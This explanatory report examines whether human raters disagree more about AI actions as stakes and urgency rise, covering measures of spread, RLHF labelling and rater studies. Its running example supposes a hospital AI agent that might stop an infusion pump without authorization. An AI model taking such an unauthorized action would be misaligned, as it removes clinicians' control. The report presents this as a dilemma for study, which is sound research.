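# How stakes and urgency change the spread of human moral judgments about AI actions

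## What is being asked, and why it matters for training AI

Companies train AI systems partly on human judgments of what those systems say and do. The people who supply these judgments, called raters or annotators, often disagree, and their disagreements matter more as AI systems move from answering questions to taking actions. It is unclear whether raters disagree more when more is at stake, when the situation leaves less time to act, or when the raters are in a hurry. No known experiment varies stakes and urgency together and reports how much judgments of an AI's action differ. Any answer therefore has to draw on related evidence from ratings of AI replies, experiments with moral dilemmas, and medical triage, the ranking of patients when there is not enough time or resources to treat everyone.

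### The infusion-pump example

A hospital runs an AI agent overnight that monitors patient data and can act in the hospital's systems on its own. The agent detects that an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, is running at ten times the usual dose. It pages the on-call clinician, who does not answer. The agent can stop the pump, but nobody has authorized it to.

Errors of this size do happen. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, reviewed 601 medication-error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki and found 21 that involved a wrong infusion rate. In five of these, a misplaced decimal point led to a tenfold rate. In one, the order for norepinephrine was 0.03 millilitres an hour and the pump ran at 0.3. Night shifts and heavy workload were among the contributing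 factors. Most of the 21 incidents did minor harm, and no report recorded more than moderate harm.

However, the agent cannot be sure that it has found an error, and stopping the pump could cut off a drug that is keeping the patient alive. The Helsinki team chose dose limits that staff could override, because intensive care sometimes calls for more than the usual maximum. *High dose insulin therapy* (Woodward, Pourmand and Mazer-Amirshahi, 2014) reviews the treatment of people poisoned by certain heart drugs with ten times the insulin dose used for high blood sugar. In one case it describes, doctors stopped the insulin abruptly and the patient's blood pressure fell again.

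Hospitals already use AI agents, though not necessarily for this. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials in which 28% of organisations had AI agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The survey was conducted for a digital security company, which has something to gain from alarm, but it raised the same concern as the example, about agents taking actions that no human operator requested.

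Authority is a large part of what makes the case hard. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts clinical AI into five levels of autonomy and separates systems that need a human's approval for each action from systems that may act, within bounds, without it. The pump agent needs approval, and the one person who could give it is not answering. Raters may also disagree about what kind of act stopping the pump would be. For *ABHBench* (2026), a set of 30 dilemmas involving humans and androids, three of its authors separately rated the androids' options. They agreed less about obedience than about harmlessness (0.80 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), mainly because they differed over whether acting without an explicit command counts as disobedience. They settled this with a rule that only explicit commands and clear legal norms count. Nobody ordered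 the pump agent to leave the pump alone, so raters could disagree about whether stopping it would be overreach, since it would break no instruction.

The example comes in four versions, in which the stakes and the time available vary separately.

| | Ample time (harm begins in three hours) | Little time (harm begins in two minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | If the rate is an error, the patient will feel sick towards morning. If it is deliberate, stopping the pump delays a minor treatment. | The same mild consequences, but the nausea will start before anyone is likely to answer the page. |
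| **High stakes** | If the rate is an error, the patient will probably die before morning. If it is deliberate, stopping the pump could be fatal. | The same grave consequences, but the agent has two minutes in which to act or leave the pump running. |

### Stakes, described urgency and rater time pressure

*Stakes* are how much harm or benefit depends on the action being judged. *Described urgency* is how little time the AI in the scenario has to act. *Rater time pressure* is how little time the person judging the action has. The two kinds of time pressure can differ, since a rater can spend ten minutes judging a scenario in which the AI has two minutes to act.

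Stakes and urgency are easy to confuse because real emergencies tend to be both grave and pressing. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests that a user might make to an AI. They gave higher ratings to requests connected with child harm, self-harm or crime, which the paper groups as direct, imminent dangers. But a danger can be grave without being imminent, and the grouping doesn't show which of the two qualities raised the ratings.

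Time pressure on raters is a separate issue, since most ratings come from people who can take as long as they like. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, asked US adults how an AI should respond in ten dilemmas, showing each dilemma twice with the order of the options reversed. The median participant took 13.9 minutes over the 20 items, or about 40 seconds each. Participants who switched sides between the two showings of a dilemma spent nine seconds longer on it than on their other dilemmas.

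A time limit on raters would reduce that hesitation without changing the facts of the case, whereas urgency described in the case changes what the agent can do. With three hours left, the agent can keep paging, try another doctor or wake the ward nurse, and a rater who dislikes both stopping the pump and leaving it alone can favour one of those options. With two minutes left, they are nearly worthless. An experiment on hurried raters is therefore weak evidence about how calm people judge a hurried agent, unless someone shows that the two kinds of pressure have the same effect.

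### Average and spread

Suppose five raters score the agent's decision to stop the pump from 1 (clearly wrong) to 7 (clearly right). They answer 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 in the low-stakes version and 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 in the high-stakes version. The average rises from 3 to 6, but the spread stays the same. Now suppose they answer 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 when stakes are low and 1, 1, 4, 7, 7 when stakes are high. The average is 4 both times, but the raters disagree much more when stakes are high.

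Most work in moral psychology, the experimental study of how people judge right and wrong, reports only the average. It would register a large effect of stakes in the first case and none in the second. For the question of disagreement, what counts is the *spread*: how far the judgments of one case differ from rater to rater. (There are several ways to measure it, and they do not always agree.)

People's average judgment can shift without any change in how divided they are. In dilemmas that set a user's autonomy against another value, Mitic and colleagues found that people chose the autonomy option 54% of the time when stakes were low and 46% when they were high. The average moved towards caution, but the split was just as even. The comparison is rough because the low-stakes and high-stakes dilemmas were different stories, and pooling them hides a good deal of variation between dilemmas. One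 of the two low-stakes dilemmas, about satire, drew a 74% majority for autonomy, so the other must have leaned the opposite way.

Li and colleagues collected harm ratings for requests that a language model had written to match specified levels of harm, from 0 (benign) to 1 (unambiguously harmful). The average rating rose with the level, but the spread of ratings was widest between levels 0.4 and 0.8.

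### How ratings become a training target

Human judgments usually shape AI behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks this process into four steps, which the pump example can illustrate.

1. Raters compare possible outputs. In one, the agent stops the pump and goes on paging; in the other, it leaves the pump running and goes on paging.
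2. If several people have judged the same pair, the developers combine their answers, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developers use the combined answers to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives a score to any output, including outputs that no human has rated.
4. They then adjust the AI itself so that it more often produces what the reward model scores highly.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train directly on the comparisons without a reward model. With either approach, developers train the model to match or maximise a label, score or rule, called the *training target*.

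Disagreement can disappear at the second step. The majority label is "stop" whether all ten raters prefer stopping the pump or six prefer it and four think it a serious breach. Developers can keep the percentage instead. For Coyne, the right choice depends on the raters' role. If they stand in for the designers and apply the designers' views to new cases, disagreement is mostly error and a single answer makes sense. If they are evidence of what a community thinks, the split is what developers want to know. If they have some authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public might, combining their votes raises the same questions of fairness as any other election.

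Training targets now come from several sources. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists human ratings, feedback from other AI models, rewards that a computer can check (a correct sum, a program that runs) and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports that preference comparisons and rubrics dominate where no automatic check exists. The pump case is an example, since no program can test whether the agent should have stopped the pump. A rubric would not remove the disagreement, because somebody has to write the criterion about acting without authority, and the people who write it may be as divided as the raters were.

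### The worry, and the opposite expectation

If spread grows with stakes, the training target is least well defined where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose 90% of all suitable raters would favour stopping the pump. A random panel of five will then have a majority against it less than 1% of the time. If only 55% would favour it, the panel will have a majority against it about 41% of the time. The label then depends largely on which raters happened to be working that day, but training gives it the same weight as any other label.

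When participants in a study for *Position* (2026), a paper on AI alignment and human reasoning, listed high-stakes uses of AI, "medical" came up 55 times and the next most common theme 22 times. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented user messages on five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, where ratings lay on average 0.60 points from their mean, than about replies on attention-deficit disorder, where the figure was 0.46. The researchers concluded that where human feedback "is most consequential, it may also be least reliable".

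Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave high marks for professional boundaries only if the AI said that it was an AI and not a professional, while another was satisfied if it didn't claim to be a therapist and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases where the more lenient one gave a 4. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's opinion.

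This is good evidence that experts can disagree about serious cases, but weaker evidence that they disagree more as cases get more serious. The spread was 0.51 for users with mild conditions, 0.50 for moderate conditions and 0.55 for severe ones, so it did not rise steadily, and there were only three raters.

There is also good reason to expect the reverse, with agreement returning at the top of the scale, because grave harms leave less to argue about than borderline ones. Some ratings of AI output fit this. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), when annotators disagreed, they were mostly one step apart, typically between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful, and almost never at opposite ends of the scale. The same pattern would appear, though, if they saw few gravely harmful outputs. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, four annotators agreed most about physical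 harm and stereotyping and least about pity and erasure (treating disabled people as if they did not exist). But erasure was also among the categories whose prompts they rated most harmful, so low agreement was not confined to trivial cases. The narrowing that Li and colleagues found above 0.8 is based on a handful of requests, because they filled their set with borderline ones and aimed for only 1% at the very top.

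The two expectations may also be about different judgments. Much of the evidence for consensus concerns how bad something is. Every rater could agree that a fatal overdose is a catastrophe and still disagree about whether an agent without authority may stop the pump, particularly when stopping it could also kill the patient.

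## How spread is measured, and how a scale can create a trend

The choice of measure can determine whether disagreement seems to grow or shrink as stakes rise. Some measures suit numerical ratings and others suit choices between options. Intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha, which are common in studies of raters, compare disagreement within cases to the variation across a whole set of cases, so neither describes disagreement about a single case.

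### Six measures of disagreement

Suppose five raters score the agent's decision to stop the pump from 1 to 7, and their scores are 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The mean here is 4, the squared distances are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, their average (the *variance*) is 0.8, and the standard deviation is 0.89. The *mean absolute deviation* is the average distance from the mean, which is also 0.8 here. Scores of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6 have the same mean absolute deviation but a larger standard deviation, 1.26, because squaring gives extra weight to scores far from the mean.

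When raters choose an option, one measure of spread is *pairwise disagreement*, the chance that two raters drawn at random from a large pool choose differently. If a share *p* of the pool would stop the pump and the rest would leave it running, this chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The factor of 2 is there because either rater could be the one who says "stop". An even split gives 0.50, the highest value, and a 90 to 10 split gives 0.18.

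*Entropy* measures how hard it is to predict a rater's choice. It is the sum of each option's share times the base-2 logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. An even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90-10 split has 0.47 bits, and an even split among three options has 1.58 bits. Entropy does not depend on the order of the options. Raters split evenly between 1 and 7 have the same entropy as raters split evenly between 4 and 5, so entropy is a poor choice for graded scales.

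The *intraclass correlation* needs ratings of many actions. Scores vary partly because some actions are better than others and partly because raters differ about the same action. In its simplest form, the intraclass correlation is the variance between actions divided by the sum of that variance and the variance among raters judging the same action. If these variances are 4 and 1, the result is 4/5, or 0.8. A value of 1 means that raters agree perfectly. Versions of the measure differ mainly in whether one rater being stricter than the others on every action counts as disagreement.

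*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same answers were paired at random. Suppose two raters judge ten actions as acceptable or unacceptable and disagree on two of them. If their twenty answers contain ten of each kind, random pairing would produce disagreement 53% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or 0.62. But if both raters accept the other eight actions, their answers contain eighteen acceptances and two rejections. Random pairing would produce disagreement only 19% of the time, so alpha drops to −0.06, although the raters disagreed just as often. A negative alpha means less agreement than expected by chance. Jafari and colleagues found an alpha of −0.203 among psychiatrists on one of their rating criteria.

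### Stable differences and occasion noise

None of these measures shows why raters differ. The book *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides up the causes of unwanted variation in professional judgments such as prison sentences. *Level noise* arises because some judges are harsher than others overall. *Pattern noise* arises because judges differ over particular cases in ways that their general harshness does not explain. Some pattern noise is lasting, as when one judge is always hard on burglars. The rest is *occasion noise*, which makes the same judge decide the same case differently on another day. The total variance is the sum of the squares of level noise, lasting pattern noise and occasion noise.

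This report calls level noise and lasting pattern noise together "stable difference." "Noise" is a loaded word for moral judgments because it implies error, and a lasting difference between two raters may be a difference in values that neither has any reason to give up.

Only repeated ratings can separate these parts. Suppose raters A and B each score two actions by the hospital's agent, stopping the pump and cancelling a duplicate blood test. A gives both a 6, while B gives the pump a 2 and the blood test a 4. B is three points stricter on average, but four points stricter on the pump and two on the test. B may have a lasting objection to agents touching pumps, or may just have been more nervous when the pump case came up. If B gives a 2 and a 4 again a week later, the lasting objection is the better explanation. If B gives both a 3 and A's scores haven't changed, the larger gap on the pump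 was probably occasion noise. The difference in average strictness also needs checking with repeated ratings, because a rater in a bad mood may score everything lower for an afternoon.

Surveys used to give AI systems people's moral preferences almost always question each person only once, according to the paper *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person in the story should sacrifice the one. Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. On average across the dilemmas, 49% of participants changed their rating, typically by about two points, and 14% crossed the midpoint.

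The researchers calculated the correlation between first and second ratings separately for each dilemma, so its average, 0.66, also gives a rough division of the spread. If occasion noise is equally large in both rounds and unrelated between them, about 66% of the variance in a single round comes from stable differences between people and about 34% from occasion noise. Removing the occasion noise would cut the standard deviation by only about a fifth. The stable share may be somewhat too high, though, if some participants remembered and repeated their earlier answers.

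Some people may have changed their answers because they had thought more about the dilemmas, and those changes would not be noise. To find out, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran a third round with 241 of the participants. Changes made after careful thought should last, but people who had shifted between the first two rounds were more likely than others to shift again. Only 16% said that thinking about a dilemma or discussing it had changed their mind, and they accounted for about 17% of the shifts between the first two rounds. Careless answering may explain some of the rest, since people may take invented dilemmas less seriously than real decisions. But the instability is not limited to dilemmas of this kind, because Rehren found in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that judgments about them were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality.

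Every dilemma set one life against five, so the study cannot show whether people become steadier as stakes rise. A study that varied the stakes could be misled if it measured steadiness by retest correlation alone. In the transplant dilemma, only 30% of participants changed their rating, the fewest for any of the six dilemmas, yet the correlation between rounds was 0.61, below the average. Presumably most people firmly rejected the act both times, so there were few lasting differences between participants to produce a high correlation.

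### Trends that come from the method

A scale with fixed ends leaves less room for disagreement when the mean rating is near either end. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation for a mean of 50 is 50, which occurs when half the raters answer 0 and half answer 100. For a mean of 90, the largest is 30, which occurs when nine in ten raters answer 100 and the rest answer 0. For a mean of 99, it is just under 10. The maximum for any mean *m* is the square root of *m*(100 − *m*).

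As ratings of grave harm approach the top of a scale, their spread must eventually shrink, even if raters' opinions remain far apart. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who gives one disaster 100 cannot show that they think another is far worse. This *ceiling effect* may account for part of the narrowing that Li and colleagues found among the most harmful requests. One check is to compare the standard deviation with the largest one possible at that mean. A standard deviation of 20 at a mean of 50 is 40% of the maximum, while one of 15 at a mean of 90 is 50%, so disagreement falls by the first measure but rises by the second. The check is crude because the maximum requires every rating to be at one end of the scale or the other, which rarely happens, but a finding that reverses under it needs better support.

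Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. Suppose raters' underlying views of how justified it is to stop the pump follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each rater says yes if their view is above a fixed threshold. When the average view is exactly at the threshold, half the raters say yes and pairwise disagreement is 0.50. If higher stakes push everyone's view up by one unit, about 84% say yes and disagreement falls to 0.27. After another one-unit shift, about 98% say yes and disagreement falls to 0.04. Measured disagreement falls even though the distance between any two raters' views stays the same.

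A yes-or-no scale can also raise measured disagreement. If nearly everyone opposes an unauthorised stop when stakes are low, raising the stakes brings the case closer to the line between yes and no, and disagreement climbs towards 0.50 even though the raters' views have moved no further apart. An experiment with only two levels of stakes could therefore find disagreement rising or falling, depending on the level it started from. Testing several levels helps, as does asking for a graded answer instead of a yes or no.

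The agreement on the answers is still real. If 98% of suitable raters would say "stop", a panel will almost always return that label, and a developer who needs only the label can rely on it. But the agreement does not show that the raters have come to think alike.

Intraclass correlation tends to err in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, with a variance of 4 between actions and 1 among raters, it was 0.8. Suppose the researchers keep only the gravest actions, which are so similar that the variance between them is 0.25. The raters disagree about each action as much as before, but the intraclass correlation drops to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Anyone comparing the two figures would think that raters disagree more about grave actions. The low values that Jafari and colleagues report for their psychiatrists, from 0.087 to 0.295, may also be partly due to AI replies that were similar in quality.

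A study could thus find that the standard deviation and the intraclass correlation both fall as stakes rise. The lower standard deviation would look like growing agreement, and the lower intraclass correlation would look like growing disagreement. A reader would need the distribution of answers to each case to tell what had happened.

### Scales without a top

On a scale with no upper limit, spread tends to grow with the mean. An experiment on punitive damages, which American juries can make a defendant pay as punishment on top of compensation, gives an idea of how large the effect can be. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reported that people widely agreed about how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be, but that their awards in dollars were erratic. The details below come from the version for lawyers, *Assessing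 Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997).

The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each read ten cases in which an injured customer sued a company. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how much it deserved punishment, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group set the punitive damages in dollars. The cases came in 28 versions, which differed in the size of the company and sometimes in the harm done. The researchers then drew random groups of twelve answers, treated the median of each group as a jury's verdict, and compared one set of 28 verdicts with another. The typical correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but 0.42 for dollars. The correlation for dollars reached 0.80 only with simulated juries of thirty.

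The dollar awards also spread out as cases became more serious. Fourteen of the versions involved a medium-sized company. In the four with an average punishment rating between 2 and 4, the range that held 95% of the simulated awards was never wider than $750,000. In the seven rated above 4, it was always wider than $1.3 million. Much of this growth disappears when spread is measured as the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom. In a case rated 3.03, the range ran from $50,000 to $800,000, a ratio of 16. In the most severely rated case, at 5.03, it ran from $200,000 to $3 million, which is almost four times as wide in dollars but a ratio of 15.

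Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared unit. If one person rates a stimulus at 200 and another rates it at 10, and a second stimulus strikes both as two and a half times as strong, they will answer 500 and 25. The gap between them widens from 190 to 475, although they agree about how the two stimuli compare. On such scales, the standard deviation is often roughly proportional to the mean, and taking logarithms or dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes that proportional growth. If people said how much the hospital should pay after a mistake by the pump agent, their answers would probably spread out as the stakes rose, but their ratings on a seven-point scale of wrongness might bunch up near the top.

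The correlations overstate the agreement on outrage and punishment. Average punishment ratings ranged from 0.46 to 5.14 across the cases, and such a wide range raises a correlation. Medians of twelve people also hide differences between individuals, and correlations ignore differences in average ratings. Women's punishment ratings were 0.37 points higher than men's on average, yet the correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.974. But the dollar awards came from simulated juries of the same size judging the same cases, so these objections do not explain why the awards were so much less consistent.

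The results may not apply to real juries, since the simulated ones never deliberated and all the cases concerned injuries to consumers. Exxon, which was then contesting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for the study. The law professor Neil Vidmar later accused the wider research programme of "avoidance, error and overreaching" in the subtitle of *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004).

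The form of a question can change which act people judge more moral, as well as the spread of their judgments. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found across six studies with 719 participants that this choice could depend on the rating task and on how the acts were presented.

### The dispute over crime seriousness

Criminologists have argued for decades about whether apparent consensus is real or a product of method. Surveys since the 1960s found that different social groups largely agree on how serious various crimes are. In one, published in 1974, Peter Rossi and colleagues had 200 Baltimore residents rate crimes from a list of 140 on a nine-point scale. Miethe (1984) reanalyzed these ratings in *Types of Consensus in Public Evaluations of Crime* and showed how much the measured consensus depends on which figures are correlated.

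The average ratings of Black and white respondents correlated at 0.897. When Miethe compared each individual's ratings with the average for the whole sample, the typical correlation was 0.567, and between pairs of individuals it was 0.311. Averaging over a group cancels out most of the disagreement among its members, so two groups can have similar average ratings even when the individuals in them disagree.

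A few extreme items can also raise the correlation across a long list. Miethe cites an earlier study by Robert Figlio in which ratings by adult and juvenile offenders in institutions had a correlation of 0.962. The correlation fell to 0.59 without the assaults.

The Baltimore ratings appear to support the idea that people agree most at the extremes. Individuals' ratings correlated most strongly with the sample average for victimless crimes (0.574; this category included selling heroin), public order offences (0.545) and violent crimes (0.535). The correlations were weaker for the moderately serious categories, white-collar crime (0.452) and property crime (0.419). But these correlations depend on how much the crimes within each category differ from one another. If the property crimes were similar in gravity, their correlation would be low even if people's ratings of each crime were no more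 scattered than usual. Miethe notes that agreement about a single act should be measured by dispersion, such as the standard deviation, but the reanalysis does not give this for each category.

In 1982 Miethe suggested that references to the law in survey instructions biased the ratings, so part of the consensus might be shared knowledge of what the law punishes. Travis, Cullen and colleagues (1986) tested this in *Impact of Instructions on Seriousness Ratings* and found that the instructions were not a major influence. The consensus therefore does not seem to come from the wording, but it is much stronger between group averages than between individuals. Anyone who relies on a few raters per case, as AI developers often do, is closer to comparing individuals than group averages.

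## How ratings of AI behaviour spread as possible harm grows

Several research groups have asked people to rate AI systems at more than one level of harm, and some have published how much the raters disagreed as well as the average ratings. These data are closer to the pump example than crime surveys are, but the raters judged users' requests or models' replies, not agents acting on their own. The groups also define "harm" differently, which explains some of the apparent conflict between their results.

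### Requests written at eleven levels of harm

Li and colleagues were looking for requests that people disagree about, and found the widest spread between harm levels 0.4 and 0.8. They took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test and had a language model write eleven versions of each, one for every harm level. A search algorithm then picked 150 of the 62,612 results. Each rater scored all 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The example given for 0 was a question about today's weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about how to traffic children across borders.

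Disagreement is highest in the middle of the scale and lower at the top, which supports the claim that people disagree most when they cannot tell whether harm will follow. The pattern doesn't show how disagreement changes with the stakes, because requests in the middle are those whose harmfulness is doubtful, not those that could do a medium amount of harm. One of the most disputed requests asked which objects academic papers most often document in cases of self-harm. A life could depend on the answer, but raters cannot know whether the person asking is a student or someone in danger. The researchers defined the top level as unambiguous, so raters agree there almost by definition.

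In all four versions of the pump example, the agent does not know whether the infusion rate is a mistake, and raising the stakes does not remove that doubt. Li and colleagues found agreement about plainly harmful requests, but that agreement may not carry over to a case that is both grave and uncertain.

The narrowing at the top of the scale is also based on only a handful of requests. The assigned levels matched the raters' own opinions loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.59, so each level probably mixes requests that raters thought mild with others they thought serious.

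Li and colleagues studied requests instead of replies because the same request can go to any model, and because safety filters usually check requests. But rating a request is easier than judging an action. Two people who both give a request 80 out of 100 may still disagree about whether the AI should refuse, answer in part or ask why the user wants to know.

Some of the spread in these ratings came from consistent differences between people. The researchers showed 100 of one person's ratings to a language model, GPT-4.1, and had it predict the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with about 25 when they gave it the group's average ratings instead. Yet demographic and psychological traits on their own explained only 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included interactions between traits. People evidently have personal standards that a questionnaire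 about age, politics or values mostly fails to capture. Since each person rated each request only once, some of this consistency could reflect a passing mood.

A few of the differences involved the most serious subjects. A reference to child harm raised the ratings by slightly different amounts depending on the rater's ethnicity, sexual orientation and politics. Hardly anyone would have called these requests harmless, so the differences concern how harmful people thought they were.

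### Chatbot conversations with a hundred raters each

Researchers could answer the question about spread more directly with an older dataset. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Between 60 and 70 people in the US and India rated each of 990 conversations, and a single group of 104 Americans rated all of the other 350. Experts at Google also labelled the degree of harm in all of the smaller set and part of the larger one as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme.

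With that many raters, anyone could calculate the spread at each degree of harm, but Aroyo and colleagues did not report it, and no known reanalysis does. They did compare agreement within ethnic groups, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most by a reliability coefficient, while White raters agreed most by entropy and by the share of raters choosing the most popular answer.

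*Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to an analysis by severity. It used all 101,286 annotations to build statistical models that predicted a rater's verdict from the rater's background and, where experts had labelled the conversation, from its degree of harm. Raters in every ethnic group responded to the degree of harm, but Indigenous and South Asian raters responded most strongly. In a preprint of the study, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), the estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones. For White raters, the two figures differed by only 11 percentage points.

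Groups can differ in how sharply they react as harm grows, which can widen the gap between their ratings. Disagreement within a group can also grow. If every Indigenous rater who did not answer "unsafe" had answered "safe", the chance that two of them disagreed would have risen from 0.32 to 0.50 as harm grew. But this increase would occur because disagreement on a yes-or-no scale rises whenever a group moves towards an even split.

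The evidence is weaker than the number of annotations suggests. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous. Going by the published counts, more than nine in ten of the benign conversations also came from the smaller of the dataset's two parts, while about three quarters of the extreme ones came from the larger. Raters of the larger part answered 24 safety questions per conversation, compared with 16 for the smaller part, and a single "yes" made the overall verdict "unsafe". Extreme conversations therefore had more chances to count as unsafe, regardless of their content. The preprint's severity analysis could not correct for this because it left out which part of the dataset a conversation came from, as that variable overlapped too much with severity.

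The preprint also assumed that the smaller set contained the more dangerous conversations, so it read several minority groups' strong reactions to that set as a sign that they were more sensitive to severity. That part of the argument fails because, as the published version notes, these conversations were less harmful on average. The comparison based on the experts' labels does not depend on that assumption.

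Homan and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when the user returned. Of 96 American raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. The share calling it unsafe was 70% among Black raters and 36% among White raters. Two raters drawn from a large pool with the same overall split would disagree 46% of the time, close to the 50% maximum. Presumably nearly all the raters thought lynching an atrocity, but they differed over whether a chatbot that failed to notice the reference had done something unsafe.

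### Whether a higher score means greater harm

When one person rates a reply 2 out of 4 and another rates it 4, they may see different amounts of harm, or they may see the same amount and use the scale differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, developed two measures of how groups use such scales. Both need a reference that sorts items into safe and unsafe, which can be either the verdicts of trained raters who follow written guidelines or the ratings of everyone outside the group.

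*Monotonic precision area* measures whether each step up the scale signals more danger. For every score, the researchers find the share of items with that score that are labelled unsafe in the reference. Suppose that for group A these shares are 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% for scores of 0 to 4, so each higher score signals more danger. For group B they are 10%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 90%, so a 3 from this group signals no more danger than a 1. To turn the shares into one number, the researchers take every pair of scores and subtract the lower score's share from the higher score's share, which gives a negative number if the share falls. They add up these differences and divide by the largest total possible. Group A gets 0.70 and group B gets 0.53.

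*Weighted recall area* measures how well a group separates unsafe items from safe ones. It is the chance that the group gives a randomly chosen unsafe item a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A group can do well on this measure even if its middle scores mean very little.

Mishra and colleagues found this pattern in ratings of AI-generated images. When they used trained raters as the reference, groups of Latine and East Asian raters had the lowest monotonic precision but separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. When they used the rest of the crowd as the reference, groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures. The researchers suggest that a crowd's collective judgment may miss harm that historically marginalised groups perceive, while the guidelines may have covered it. They also analysed an older set of 107,620 online comments rated for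 toxicity. In that set, higher scores from people who considered religion important predicted what the rest of the crowd thought toxic less well, and scores from raters aged 18 to 24 tracked the crowd's view most closely.

These measure how people respond to severity, not how widely their ratings spread. Two groups could do equally well on both and still rate the same images two points apart. Something similar happened among the four annotators in *DisaBench*, the study of harms to disabled people. Their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

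Raters can give different scores for reasons other than disagreement, so ratings may spread out as stakes rise even if disagreement does not grow. For example, if some raters use all the middle scores to mean "I'm not sure", ratings of doubtful cases will spread out even when raters have the same doubts. This could explain part of the wider spread in the middle of Li and colleagues' scale, though nobody has tested it.

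### Disagreement about the most harmful replies

Studies of AI output do not consistently find that raters agree at the high end of the harm scale. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports high overall agreement on the harmfulness of replies from four models, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.799. Agreement was lower for two of the models, for different reasons. Alpha was 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which refused to answer so often that more than half of the disagreements were between the two lowest ratings. It was 0.689 for Mistral's Pixtral 12B, where raters disagreed notably at the high end of the scale.

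The lower coefficient therefore reflects the less worrying dispute, since whether a refusal scores 0 or 1 matters much less to a developer than whether a reply is moderately or severely harmful. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, annotators were mostly one step apart, but disagreements were again larger for Mistral's models than for the others. High average agreement may be due in large part to plainly harmless replies, and it can hide disputes about the few that are not.

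How much raters disagree may depend more on the kind of harm than on the amount. *Just a strange pic* (2025) analysed the comments people wrote while rating the safety of AI-generated images. Comments about care, purity or equality were associated with higher harm ratings, but only those about care and purity were also associated with slightly lower agreement among raters. So people can see an image as more harmful without disagreeing more about it.

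### Two studies of clinicians

In two studies from 2026, mental health professionals rated chatbots on matters as serious as suicide, and the level of agreement differed greatly between the studies. Agreement was lower in the study by Jafari and colleagues, in which three psychiatrists scored each reply on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and potential for harm. The intraclass correlation for all the ratings together was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variance came from differences between the replies.

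The spread did not rise steadily with the severity of the user's condition or closely follow the seriousness of the risk. The researchers write that replies about suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, but in their table the spread was largest for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. Ratings of those replies lay on average 0.602 points from their mean, followed by 0.598 for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. The figure was only 0.495 for replies that might reinforce hopelessness, which is also a serious matter in a depressed person.

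The two extremes, suicidal thoughts and attention-deficit disorder, still differ by 0.137 points, with a 95% confidence interval (0.024 to 0.256) that excludes zero. Jafari and colleagues think the gap comes from different tolerances for risk and different views about how directive an AI should be.

The psychiatrists also seem to have disagreed less about harm than about the proper role of an AI. For replies from GPT-5, their ratings differed from the mean by an average of 0.370 points on the severity of potential harm and 0.921 points on boundaries, meaning how clearly the reply set out what an AI can and cannot do. Part of this gap may come from harm ratings crowding towards one end of the scale.

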